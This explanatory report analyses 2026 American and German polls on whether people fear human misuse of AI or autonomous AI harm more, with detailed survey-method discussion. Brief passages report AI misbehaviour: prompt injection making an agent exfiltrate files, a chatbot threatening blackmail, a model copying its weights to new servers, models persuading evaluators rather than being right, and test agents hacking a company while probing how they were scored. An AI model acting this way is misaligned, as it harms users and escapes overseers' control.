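# Human misuse or autonomous AI: whom the public expects to cause an AI disaster

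## What counts as misuse, what counts as AI acting on its own, and how polls ask

More Americans fear what people will do with artificial intelligence than what AI will do by itself, by 52 per cent to 33 in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the pollster asks.

The fear that people will misuse AI and the fear that AI will act on its own are mostly about the same general-purpose systems, which can write text and computer code, make images and answer questions in almost any field. Some, called agents, can also browse the web, run programs and send messages with little human oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. The report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments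 at Bletchley Park, also found that criminal groups and attackers with ties to states already use such systems in their operations. Before these systems existed, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, wrote about machines that might escape human control.

### Four terms

Misuse is harm that a person, group, company or state intends and uses an AI system to bring about. A gang that has a language model write the malicious software for a ransom attack is misusing the model. The intention settles the matter, even where the victim cannot see it. Suppose somebody hides instructions in a web page, and another person's AI agent reads the page and sends off its owner's files. To the owner it looks as though the agent has gone wrong by itself, but somebody planned the theft, so it is misuse. (Researchers call the trick prompt injection.)

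Autonomous AI harm is harm that an AI system causes by its own course of action and that no person intended. In one documented mild case, an early version of a leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and expose them, although nobody had meant it to threaten anyone. The grave cases are still hypothetical, such as an agent that is ordered to keep a data centre running and cuts off a hospital's electricity to do it.

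Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its makers or users intended. The term refers to a cause of trouble, not to the resulting damage. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin. This mismatch harmed nobody. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right, but no better at getting it right. In that case the goal itself was flawed, because evaluators' approval is a poor measure of whether an answer is true.

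Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. An example would be an agent that rents servers in several countries, pays for them with money it makes online, and starts a new copy whenever somebody switches one off. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, treat such scenarios as hypothetical, but they report a laboratory study in which a model, given the chance, copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Models of that time could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks.

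Loss of control can happen without AI acting on its own. The first edition of the same review, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), divides loss-of-control scenarios by whether AI systems actively undermine human control and, if so, whether somebody designed or instructed them to. A saboteur might give such an instruction, as might somebody who had grown attached to an AI system and wanted to free it. The saboteur's case is misuse that ends in loss of control. Loss of control can also be passive, when people leave so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back, even though no system resisted them.

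### Cases that fit neither answer

The two dangers look like opposites until one tries to sort particular disasters into them. The four that follow are invented.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system controls the valves of a chemical plant. Its designers forgot that one sensor freezes in cold weather, so when the sensor fails, the system reads it as normal and releases chlorine over a town. This is not misuse, because no one intended it. But saying that the AI acted on its own would overstate its autonomy, since a badly built thermostat fails in the same way.

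A company tests a new agent and finds that it sometimes breaks into other firms' computers to finish a task. The managers release it anyway because a rival is about to launch, and within a month it has shut down a port. The harm is autonomous by the definition above because the managers didn't intend it, but many people would still say that the managers caused it.

A government puts an AI system in command of armed drones and lets it fire without human approval. The system mistakes a convoy of ambulances for an attack and fires on it. The government did intend to kill with the system, but not to kill the people in the convoy.

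A thief tells an AI agent to steal card numbers from one shop. The agent finds that the shop's supplier also runs the region's payment network, breaks into the network as well, and brings it down. The crime begins as misuse, but most of the damage comes from a step the thief neither ordered nor wanted.

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* states that a list of answers should cover every reasonable response and that the answers should not overlap. "People using AI" and "AI on its own" meet neither condition. The chlorine leak fits neither answer, while the drones and the thief's agent fit both. A respondent thinking of any of these cases must still choose one answer or decline to choose. The share who name people will therefore include some who are thinking of companies that are reckless but intend no harm, and the share who name AI will include some who are thinking of ordinary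 breakdowns. Pollsters can't tell how many without asking a follow-up question.

### Four ways to ask

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of two or more answers as the greater concern, as in "Which worries you more, people using AI to do grave harm, or AI doing grave harm on its own?" It is the only format that gives a ranking directly, but it doesn't measure how worried respondents are about each answer. Suppose everybody in one town rates their worry about misuse at 9 out of 10 and about autonomous harm at 8, while everybody in the next town answers 2 and 1. In both towns, 100 per cent of respondents would pick people using AI to do grave harm.

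The result also depends on how the options are labelled. In January 2002 Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52 per cent chose domestic policy and 34 per cent foreign policy. When "the war on terrorism" replaced foreign policy, 33 per cent chose domestic policy and 52 per cent the war on terrorism. In a split-sample experiment like this, respondents are assigned a wording at random, so any difference in the answers larger than chance would explain comes from the wording. "Autonomous AI agents" and "AI that escapes human control" might therefore draw different shares.

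*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that only 11 per cent of the questions in a database of surveys from 2014 to 2023 offered "I don't know" as an answer. Without that option, people who have no opinion tend to choose one of the answers listed.

With separate ratings, pollsters ask about one danger at a time, for example "How worried are you that people will use AI to do grave harm: very, fairly, not very or not at all?", and then ask the same about AI acting on its own. Respondents can rate both high, so the answers show how worried people are about each danger. They are less useful for ranking the two. Someone who answers "very worried" twice has not said which danger they would put first, and a gap of a few points between two high figures may reflect little more than the order of the questions.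 In a December 2008 poll that Pew Research Center describes, 88 per cent of people were dissatisfied with the state of the country when the question came straight after one about President Bush's performance, compared with 78 per cent when it did not.

A pick-list question offers several risks and lets respondents tick one or more, as in "Which of these worry you most? Choose up to three: job losses, fraud, cyberattacks, new weapons, false news, AI that people cannot control." It shows which risks stand out among many, but the size of each share depends on how finely the pollster divides the list. This example lists about four kinds of misuse and only one kind of autonomous harm, so people who fear misuse spread their ticks. Adding the misuse shares together does not fix this, because it can count the same person up to three times.

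Long lists also invite skimming. Good Authority, a political science site, explains that respondents have to weigh all the options at once, and that those with little motivation settle for an answer that is merely good enough. Pew Research Center tested the point in 2018 on 4,581 American adults. Half of them ticked whatever applied on a list of misfortunes in their family, and the others had to answer yes or no to each item. The item-by-item version tends to give the more accurate answers, and Pew now generally avoids tick-lists. (Confusingly, Pew calls the yes-or-no version "forced choice", which is not the sense used here.)

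Two British surveys from 2023, run by the same government bodies and reported by Dreksler and colleagues, show how much the question format can matter. When people rated each risk separately, 70 per cent of the British public were fairly or very worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and 67 per cent about AI-enabled bioweapons, compared with 61 per cent about losing control of power-seeking AI systems. When people could choose up to three risks from a list of nine, the order reversed, with 34 per cent picking humans losing control over AI and 23 per cent picking cybercrime and terrorism. The items do not match exactly, so the format may not explain the whole reversal. False information was a separate item on the list, and some people who had misuse in mind probably chose it instead. The figures are too old to show what Britons think now.

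An open-ended question, such as "What, if anything, worries you most about AI?", lets respondents answer in their own words, and researchers then sort the replies into categories. This is the best way to learn what people think of unprompted, but it doesn't reliably show what they would agree to if asked. After the 2008 presidential election, 58 per cent of voters chose the economy as the issue that had mattered most to them when Pew Research Center offered it among five answers. When the question was open-ended, only 35 per cent named the economy, and 43 per cent named something that was not among the five. So a worry that few people mention may still be common. Many respondents also leave the box empty or write only a word or two, a weakness that Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* examines. Replies can also be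 hard to sort, since one such as "it will get out of hand" could refer to either misuse or AI acting on its own.

### From a thousand people to a country

Pollsters question a sample of people to estimate what the whole population thinks. Ideally each adult has the same chance of selection, but some kinds of people are easier to reach than others, so pollsters weight the answers to correct for this. If graduates make up half of the sample but a third of the population, pollsters multiply the weight of each graduate's answer by two thirds and everybody else's by one and a third. Not all researchers do this. Among 112 studies of opinion on AI for which Dreksler and colleagues had the information, 43 per cent had recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments, and 18 per cent had used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection.

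Even a perfect random sample misses the true figure by a little. The margin of error gives the likely size of the miss. For 1,000 people and an answer that half of them choose, it is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points either way. The 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence: if pollsters drew many such samples, ranges of this width would contain the true share about 95 times in 100. A subgroup of 250 has a margin twice as wide. So, nearly, does the gap between two popular answers to the same question, because a person who moves from one to the other changes both. Weighting usually widens the margin further. None of this covers a slanted question or a sample that has left out people of a certain kind, and no increase in numbers cures either.

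### Likelihood, severity and worry

Bengio and colleagues define a risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Worry is a feeling that may follow either of them or neither. Suppose a woman thinks it almost certain that criminals will use AI to empty some bank accounts, and gives AI a one in a hundred chance of killing everybody. She considers misuse the more likely harm and autonomous AI the worse one, but we can't tell from this which worries her more.

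Most polls ask only how concerned people are. Dreksler and colleagues point out that it is usually unclear whether respondents are considering how likely a harm is or only how much they would mind if it happened. It is also unclear whether they are thinking of themselves or of society.

Two American polls from September 2026 show the difference between asking about concern and asking about the level of risk. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 73 per cent very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Public First survey for Politico that asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent thought it almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The 37 per cent who rated the risk above moderate are about half the share who told Quinnipiac they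 were concerned. The figures need not conflict, since even a small chance of extinction is reason enough for concern.

Researchers can ask about likelihood and severity separately. In a 2018 survey, which Dreksler and colleagues also describe, 2,000 American adults rated a range of global risks for how likely each was within ten years and how great its impact would be. They rated harmful consequences of AI as the least likely and the second least severe, though still above "moderate" in impact. A single question about concern would not have shown this difference. Similarly, when a poll asks which danger concerns respondents more, those who answer "people" may think misuse is more likely, think it would be worse, or only find it easier to picture.

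## Two American polls of September 2026 that put the question directly

In the second half of September 2026, two national polls asked Americans about human misuse of AI and about AI acting on its own. CBS News and the polling company YouGov had people rate each danger separately, while Quinnipiac University had them choose between the two. Both polls found more concern about misuse. Quinnipiac's result alone would suggest that only a minority fear autonomous AI, but the CBS poll found that most Americans do.

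### What Americans had just heard

In July 2026, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, a swarm of them hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes this as one of a spate of security breaches that put pressure on President Trump's hands-off approach to AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, so it counts as autonomous AI harm rather than misuse.

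People who saw only the headlines might have classed the incident as human misuse. "OpenAI's agents hacked a company" can sound like something OpenAI did on purpose, and most people associate hacking with criminals. So the news may not have made everyone who heard it more afraid of AI that acts on its own.

The Blaze reports that in September, current and former employees of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, warned that AI could kill everybody if people were not careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a post in favour of slowing AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race.

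CBS and YouGov interviewed people from 16 to 18 September, and Quinnipiac from 24 to 27 September. On 29 September Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety measures, including outside assessments of their models. Quinnipiac published its results the next day, but its respondents had answered before the announcement, so their distrust of AI companies was not a reaction to the agreement.

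### Quinnipiac's forced choice

Quinnipiac polled 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents, while 12 per cent had no opinion and 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity. (The figures add up to 99 because of rounding.) Quinnipiac reports no separate figure for people equally concerned about both, and any such people are presumably among those with no opinion.

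Among the people who chose a side, the share who chose humans is

52 / (52 + 33) ≈ 0.61,

so the split is about 61 to 39. This is the figure to set beside polls that don't let people decline to answer, although it assumes that the undecided would have split in the same way as everyone else. They may not have. But even if all 12 per cent with no opinion had picked autonomous agents, agents would have had 45 per cent, which is still less than 52.

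Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the lead. In a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error for the gap between the two answers would be

1.96 × √((0.52 + 0.33 − 0.19²) / 1,202) ≈ 0.051,

or 5.1 points. The 0.19 is the gap itself. For a single answer the corresponding margin would be 2.8 points, and Quinnipiac's published margin of 3.5 is wider, presumably because it allows for weighting. Widening the margin for the gap in the same proportion gives about 6.3 points. The true gap is then probably somewhere between 13 and 25 points, so misuse is ahead, but not by an amount that anyone should quote to the nearest point.

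According to a July methods statement by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the pollsters weight their samples of adults to match the population by region, gender, age, education and race, and also adjust for party identification and 2024 presidential vote.

The wording probably matters more than the sample. Quinnipiac's release describes the first answer as "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity". Some respondents will have taken "humanity" literally and thought of engineered plagues, while others will have thought of crimes against individuals, such as using a chatbot to defraud a pensioner. The second answer was about "autonomous AI agents", a term that many people may not know. It is also narrower than "AI", because a person might fear an AI system that runs a power grid without thinking of it as an agent. If the term discouraged people from choosing that answer, plainer words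 would have produced a figure higher than 33 per cent, but Quinnipiac did not test another version.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist and associate dean at Quinnipiac, said in the release that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The result doesn't support the word "much", because a forced-choice question doesn't measure how much more each respondent worries about one danger than the other.

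In the same poll, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat concerned, 14 per cent not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all. Since 73 per cent were concerned about survival and only 48 per cent did not pick humans as the greater concern, at least 25 per cent of the sample must have been concerned about survival and also picked humans. That is about half of the 52 per cent who chose human misuse.

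This doesn't prove that they also feared autonomous AI, because the survival question did not specify how the threat would arise. A respondent might have imagined a government or terrorist group using AI to kill everyone. But the answers do rule out the idea that nearly everyone who chose misuse saw nothing worse in AI than petty crime.

A quarter of the sample had little or no concern about humanity's survival, but only about 15 per cent did not choose between humans and agents. So at least 10 per cent named one as the greater concern despite worrying little about survival. Some of these people will have been concerned about lesser harms, and others may have picked an answer because the interviewer asked for one.

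### The CBS News ratings

CBS News and YouGov questioned 2,051 adults, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. They weighted the sample by gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote, much as Quinnipiac did. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. The article's text gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how large the difference is.

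CBS asked about worry, which is weaker than expectation. The headline of Salvanto's video report, *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*, blurs the distinction.

The CBS wording also covers smaller harms than Quinnipiac's. "Harm people" includes a pensioner who loses savings to a scam and a teenager whose classmates share a fake nude image of her. People can easily think of such cases, but most have probably never met anyone harmed by an AI system acting on its own. Misuse might therefore have a larger lead in the CBS poll than in one about harm to humanity, but checking this would require the percentages.

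When people rate two AI risks separately, a general dislike of AI can raise both ratings, a problem that a forced choice avoids. CBS found that people who think AI is poised to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other respects. A man who expects a machine to take over his job may say he worries about both rogue models and criminals mainly because he has come to dislike AI, which would make his two answers less informative than they look. But that general dislike gives no reason to expect him to rate one risk above the other, so it can't easily explain why misuse ranked higher.

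CBS also reports that opinions on AI in general do not closely follow age or party. Although this finding is not specific to these two questions, it makes it less likely that one party's supporters account for the whole result.

### How both results can be true

The same people could have given both polls' results, even though only a third of Quinnipiac's respondents chose autonomous agents and most of CBS's worried about AI acting on its own. For example, 100 respondents could rate their worry about each danger from 0 to 10, with anyone who gives a 6 or more counted as worried.

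| Respondents | Worry about misuse | Worry about autonomous AI | Answer to a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 8 | People using AI |
| 20 | 7 | 8 | AI on its own |
| 12 | 7 | 3 | People using AI |
| 13 | 2 | 4 | AI on its own |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | No answer |

In a hypothetical group of 100 people asked to choose one threat, 52 pick people using AI, 33 pick AI on its own and 15 give no answer, almost exactly as Quinnipiac found. When the same people rate each threat separately, 72 are worried about misuse and 60 about autonomous AI, the same order CBS found. All 60 who worry about autonomous AI also worry about misuse, so a majority fears both.

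Most of the gap in the forced choice comes from the 40 people in the first row. They are very worried about autonomous AI and, along with 20 others, give it the highest rating in the table. But the forced choice doesn't record that worry, because they rate misuse one point higher. The average ratings for the whole group are 6.3 for misuse and 5.8 for autonomous AI, a difference of about half a point on a ten-point scale.

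The 13 people in the fourth row have the opposite effect. They aren't worried about either danger, but they count towards the 33 who pick AI on its own. A newspaper reporting that "a third of people fear rogue AI" would have included these 13 and left out the 40 who do fear it.

In a second hypothetical group of 100 people, 52 rate misuse at 9 and autonomous AI at 2, 33 rate misuse at 3 and autonomous AI at 4, and 15 rate both at 1. Quinnipiac's question would produce the same 52 to 33 split as in the first group, even though nobody in the second is worried about autonomous AI. The CBS poll's finding that most Americans do worry about AI acting on its own is inconsistent with the second group.

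Separate ratings can also mislead. In a third group, 60 people rate misuse at 7 and autonomous AI at 8, 12 rate misuse at 7 and autonomous AI at 3, and the other 28 rate both at 1. As in the first group, 72 are worried about misuse and 60 about autonomous AI. But in a forced choice, 60 of them would pick AI on its own and only 12 would pick people. So more people can worry about misuse even when most rank autonomous AI first. Quinnipiac's poll settles the matter here, since far more of its respondents put misuse first.

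Together, though not separately, the two polls support the claim that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own, but more of them put misuse first than put autonomous AI first. This assumes that the polls measured roughly the same opinions, even though one asked about harming people and the other about harming humanity, and the interviews were a week apart.

Quinnipiac's own poll contains a similar pair of results on another subject. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China in AI. But when they had to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of AI innovation, 81 per cent put safety first and only 14 per cent innovation, as International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports. The two shares, 69 and 81, add up to 150, so at least half of the sample both thought it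 important to stay ahead of China and put safety before innovation. Anyone who saw only the 14 per cent might conclude that Americans care little about the race. (Staying ahead of China is not quite the same as being at the forefront of innovation, so the comparison is a loose one.)

### What people want done about it

Most of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted limits on AI, whichever danger they put first. Ninety-one per cent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74 per cent who thought it very important. Eighty-six per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it.

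These answers don't show which danger people had in mind. An independent safety standard could require a company to check whether its model will help a customer make a nerve agent and whether its AI agents will break out of a test. Someone who fears only terrorists or only rogue AI agents could support it.

Distrust of AI companies also doesn't show whether people expect a disaster to come from human misuse or autonomous AI. Of the respondents, 3 per cent had a lot of trust in the leaders of these companies, 21 per cent had some, 29 per cent had not so much and 45 per cent had none at all. A person might suspect that these leaders would sell a dangerous tool to anybody who pays, or that they would release an agent they can't control. The first suspicion fits a fear of misuse, but the second could lead to either answer, depending on whether the respondent blames the managers or the agent.

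Quinnipiac offered four answers on the pace of AI development. Thirty per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, 47 per cent wanted them to slow down, 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent wanted them to speed up, according to El Balad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

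CBS, by contrast, found that very few people thought AI should be stopped completely. Quinnipiac had asked only about a temporary stop to powerful systems, which is much easier to agree to than giving up AI for good. The Public First survey for Politico asked about a pause to reduce the risks and found 48 per cent in favour and 31 per cent for carrying on. CBS's respondents also had reasons for not wanting to stop. Most thought the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China, and that it could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. They thought companies and the government should share responsibility for managing AI, and more of them wanted the government to restrict it than to promote it.

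### One reading, no trend

No known earlier poll used Quinnipiac's wording, so nobody can tell whether the events of the summer changed the split. Perhaps only 20 per cent would have chosen autonomous agents in June, before the Hugging Face attack and the warnings from Anthropic's staff raised the figure to 33 per cent. Or the news may have made no difference because most people had barely heard of it. Earlier AI polls by the same two organisations don't help. CBS's report on its May survey (CBS News, 2026) covered matters such as jobs, not who might do harm.

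Quinnipiac did repeat some other questions from its March poll, for which it had interviewed 1,397 adults by phone. In March, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, as Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports. In September the figure was 53 per cent. The margin of error for a change between these two polls is about

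√(3.3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.8 points,

so a fall of 2 points could easily be chance. Opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own community rose from 65 to 72 per cent, which is more than chance would normally produce. In March, though, people who objected to data centres mostly gave the cost of electricity, the use of water and noise as their reasons, and none of these has much to do with rogue agents.

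The steady figure on harm and good does not show that the summer's news had little effect on opinion about AI, because it concerns daily life rather than catastrophe. A woman who uses a chatbot to plan her meals might have read about the Hugging Face attack, become much more afraid of autonomous agents, and still expect AI to do her more good than harm from day to day.

No poll has yet repeated the question. The next national poll on AI, from the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, came out on 8 October 2026 and asked about other things. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. The poll also found a clearer difference between the parties than CBS had described. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared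 with about half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Democrats and Republicans could disagree about the speed of development and still rank misuse and autonomous AI in the same order.

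## A German survey that rates expectation and risk separately

The two American polls asked people how worried they were about misuse and autonomous AI, but not whether they expected either to happen. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 German adults to rate statements about AI separately for likelihood and risk. On average, respondents rated loss of control almost as risky as criminal misuse but much less likely. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) put the same statements to 119 academic AI experts, whose ratings of the two dangers differed more than the public's.

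### Seventy-one statements and four scales

Respondents read short statements that completed the phrase "In 10 years, AI", such as "raises our standard of living" or "destroys many jobs". Researchers at RWTH Aachen University drew up 71 of these from earlier studies and expert workshops. They wanted the list to cover the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education, which the sociologist Niklas Luhmann regarded as the core systems of modern society. They did not set out to compare misuse with autonomous AI harm.

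To spare people a long questionnaire, the researchers gave each respondent 15 statements picked at random. Each statement therefore received about

1,100 × 15 / 71 ≈ 232 ratings.

Respondents rated every statement on six-point scales, which have no midpoint and so allow no neutral answer. Four scales ran from "will not happen" to "will happen", from low to high risk for the respondent personally, from useless to useful, and, for overall value, from negative to positive. The researchers left a fifth scale, for harm to society, out of the analysis because its ratings followed those for personal risk so closely (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match).

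The researchers converted the answers to scores from −100 to +100 and averaged them. They print the averages with percentage signs, but loss of control's expectation score of 18.1 means that the average answer was slightly on the "will happen" side, not that 18 per cent of Germans expected it. The average also doesn't show how far people disagreed. A score of 18 could result if nearly everyone leaned slightly towards "will happen", or if 59 out of 100 respondents were certain it would happen and the other 41 were certain it wouldn't.

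### Criminals and loss of control

The statement "is misused by criminals" scored 67.7 on expectation and 68.4 on risk. "Can no longer be controlled by humans" scored 18.1 on expectation and 57.2 on risk. The two statements differ by about 50 points on expectation but only about 11 on risk.

Criminal misuse had the highest risk score of all 71 statements and the second-highest expectation score, just behind self-driving cars. Loss of control also scored above the average for all statements on both scales, which was 12.7 for expectation and 34.7 for risk.

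With 232 ratings for each statement, some of either gap could be chance. Individual ratings of expectation had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, of 66.7 points. The margin of error for the difference between two statements is then roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 66.7² / 232) ≈ 12 points.

For risk, the standard deviation was 56.4, which gives a margin of about 10 points. Both margins are approximate because the standard deviations cover all the statements together. The gap in expectation is about four times its margin, but the gap in risk is barely larger than its margin. Germans therefore clearly thought criminal misuse was more likely, but they may have seen almost no difference in risk between the two dangers.

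### Four more statements

Four other statements describe AI as deadly or hostile. The last two columns of the table show how far each scored below criminal misuse.

| In 10 years, AI … | Expectation | Risk | Gap in expectation | Gap in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | – | – |
| determines warfare | 23.8 | 66.4 | 43.9 | 2.0 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | 57.2 | 49.6 | 11.2 |
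| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | 39.3 | 79.3 | 29.1 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | 87.5 | 26.1 |
| decides about our death | −33.3 | 50.5 | 101.0 | 17.9 |

All five statements score below criminal misuse, and by more on expectation than on risk. This is partly because expectation scores vary more across the full list, with a standard deviation of about 29 points compared with 19 for risk. From that alone, we would expect the expectation gaps to be about one and a half times as large as the risk gaps, but every expectation gap in the table is at least 2.7 times the corresponding risk gap.

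Respondents rated warfare and loss of control nearly as risky as criminal misuse, but the statements "destroys humanity" and "considers humans as a threat" each scored more than 25 points lower on risk than criminal misuse did.

The statements also don't exactly describe harm by autonomous AI. "Determines warfare" would be true if generals let an AI system choose their targets, even though that is a case of people using AI. "Decides about our death" may have made some respondents think of a hospital that lets software decide when to end life support. "Considers humans as a threat" describes an attitude that an AI system could have without harming anybody.

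Respondents expected AI to act by itself. "Independently drives automobiles" had the highest expectation score on the list, 68.9, and "Makes independent decisions that affect our lives" scored 33.6. Respondents were less inclined to expect that humans would lose control of AI (18.1), and on average they did not expect it to destroy humanity (−19.8).

Respondents did not expect every harm with people behind it, either. "Supervises our private life" scored 55.6 on expectation and 67.1 on risk, much like criminal misuse, and presumably a government or company would do the supervising. But "is influenced by an elite" scored only 27.8 and 45.1. Respondents may find misuse by criminals more believable than influence by an elite. Brauner and colleagues note that an earlier study by some of the same researchers, with a younger and unrepresentative sample, also found that people thought cyber security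 threats very likely and disliked them more than any other prospect.

### What people meant by risk

The risk scores don't measure how bad people thought each outcome would be. "Destroys humanity" scored 42.3, almost the same as "decides who gets an important financial loan", at 42.1. AI that decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals scored 58.0. Hardly anyone would consider that worse than human extinction, so many respondents probably gave extinction a low risk rating because they thought it would not happen.

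That would be a sensible way to answer if risk combines probability with severity. It would also change what the near-tie between loss of control and criminal misuse means. Suppose a respondent thinks criminal misuse is 90 per cent likely, with damage of 5 out of 10, and loss of control is 45 per cent likely, with damage of 9. Multiplying likelihood by damage gives 4.5 for criminal misuse and about 4.1 for loss of control. The respondent would rate them almost equally risky despite thinking loss of control would be nearly twice as bad.

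But respondents can't all have reasoned like this. If they had, statements with low expectation scores would generally have had low risk scores too. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance. The risk score probably mixes probability, severity and a general sense of unease, in proportions that vary by respondent.

The scale for overall value should have been clearer, because it asked respondents to assume that the development had come true and rate it as positive or negative. Yet criminal misuse scored −66.1 and the destruction of humanity −43.4. Taken literally, these scores mean that respondents considered criminal misuse of AI worse than the destruction of humanity.

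Respondents' haste is a better explanation. They rated fifteen statements on five scales, which makes 75 ratings, and half of them finished the whole questionnaire, including questions about their personality, in 9.8 minutes or less. They therefore spent less than eight seconds on each rating, on average. Brauner and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check or took less than a third of the typical time, but they acknowledge that their method captures quick impressions rather than careful assessments. The exact score for extinction therefore means little, although a difference of 50 points between two statements is still worth taking seriously.

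### The experts' answers

AI experts usually expected more of AI than the public did and saw less risk in it. Across all 71 statements, the experts averaged 25.2 on expectation and 19.3 on risk, while the public averaged 12.7 and 34.7. But the experts did not follow that pattern on the six statements about misuse, loss of control and killing. The table gives the experts' scores on those six, with the difference from the public's in brackets.

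| In 10 years, AI … | Experts' expectation | Experts' risk |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 (+22.8) | 77.8 (+9.4) |
| determines warfare | 39.8 (+16.0) | 72.0 (+5.6) |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 (−42.3) | 43.9 (−13.3) |
| decides about our death | −38.3 (−5.0) | 23.5 (−27.0) |
| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 (−35.1) | 23.3 (−16.0) |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 (−56.2) | 30.7 (−11.6) |

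The experts gave criminal misuse their highest score on both expectation and risk. They also rated it as riskier than the public did, along with 16 other statements, including several about surveillance and the news. On loss of control, the public leaned towards "will happen" and the experts towards "will not happen". The public's expectations exceeded the experts' by the most on the destruction of humanity.

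The experts' ratings of criminal misuse and loss of control differed by 115 points on expectation and 34 on risk, much more than the public's did. The public's ratings also differed much more on expectation than on risk. Because every statement began "In 10 years", an expert who expected people to lose control of AI in 2050 would still have answered that it would not happen.

The expert scores are much less precise than the public's because each statement had only about 25 expert ratings, which gives a single expectation score a margin of error of about 26 points. The 13-point difference between experts and the public on the risk of losing control could easily be chance. The differences of 42 points on expecting loss of control and 56 points on expecting the destruction of humanity are too large for chance to explain easily.

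Brauner and colleagues invited about 450 researchers, including their own contacts and people who had recently published AI papers, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. Of the 139 who got past the opening page, they kept 119, including 77 from Germany and 10 from the Netherlands. A margin of error would not account for any bias from recruiting experts this way. Colleagues who forward a survey to one another may well share opinions, and people who worry a lot about loss of control may have been rare in these networks.

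Calling them all experts is also generous. Only 57 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, while 51 said they were well informed and 11 claimed just basic knowledge. Half had worked in the field for five years or less.

The experts and the public differed in age, gender and survey language as well as in their knowledge of AI. The experts had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 78 per cent of them were men, compared with 48 per cent of the public. Older members of the public saw somewhat more risk in AI, so age may explain a little of the difference in perceived risk. The experts answered in English and the public in German, and a translation can make a statement sound more or less alarming.

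### How each group weighed risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues also examined how far risk and benefit each shaped people's overall opinion of AI. They averaged each person's ratings over that person's 15 statements, then used a regression to find the formula that best predicted the overall value score from the risk and benefit scores. For the public the formula is approximately

value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit,

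and for the experts

value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit.

If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one rates its risk 10 points higher, the formula predicts that this person's overall score will be 3.6 points lower. Among experts, the same difference in risk would lower the score by only about 2 points. Rating the benefit 10 points higher would raise the score by about 7 points for the public and 6 for experts. Benefit therefore has about twice as much weight as risk in the public's opinion of AI, and about three times as much in the experts'.

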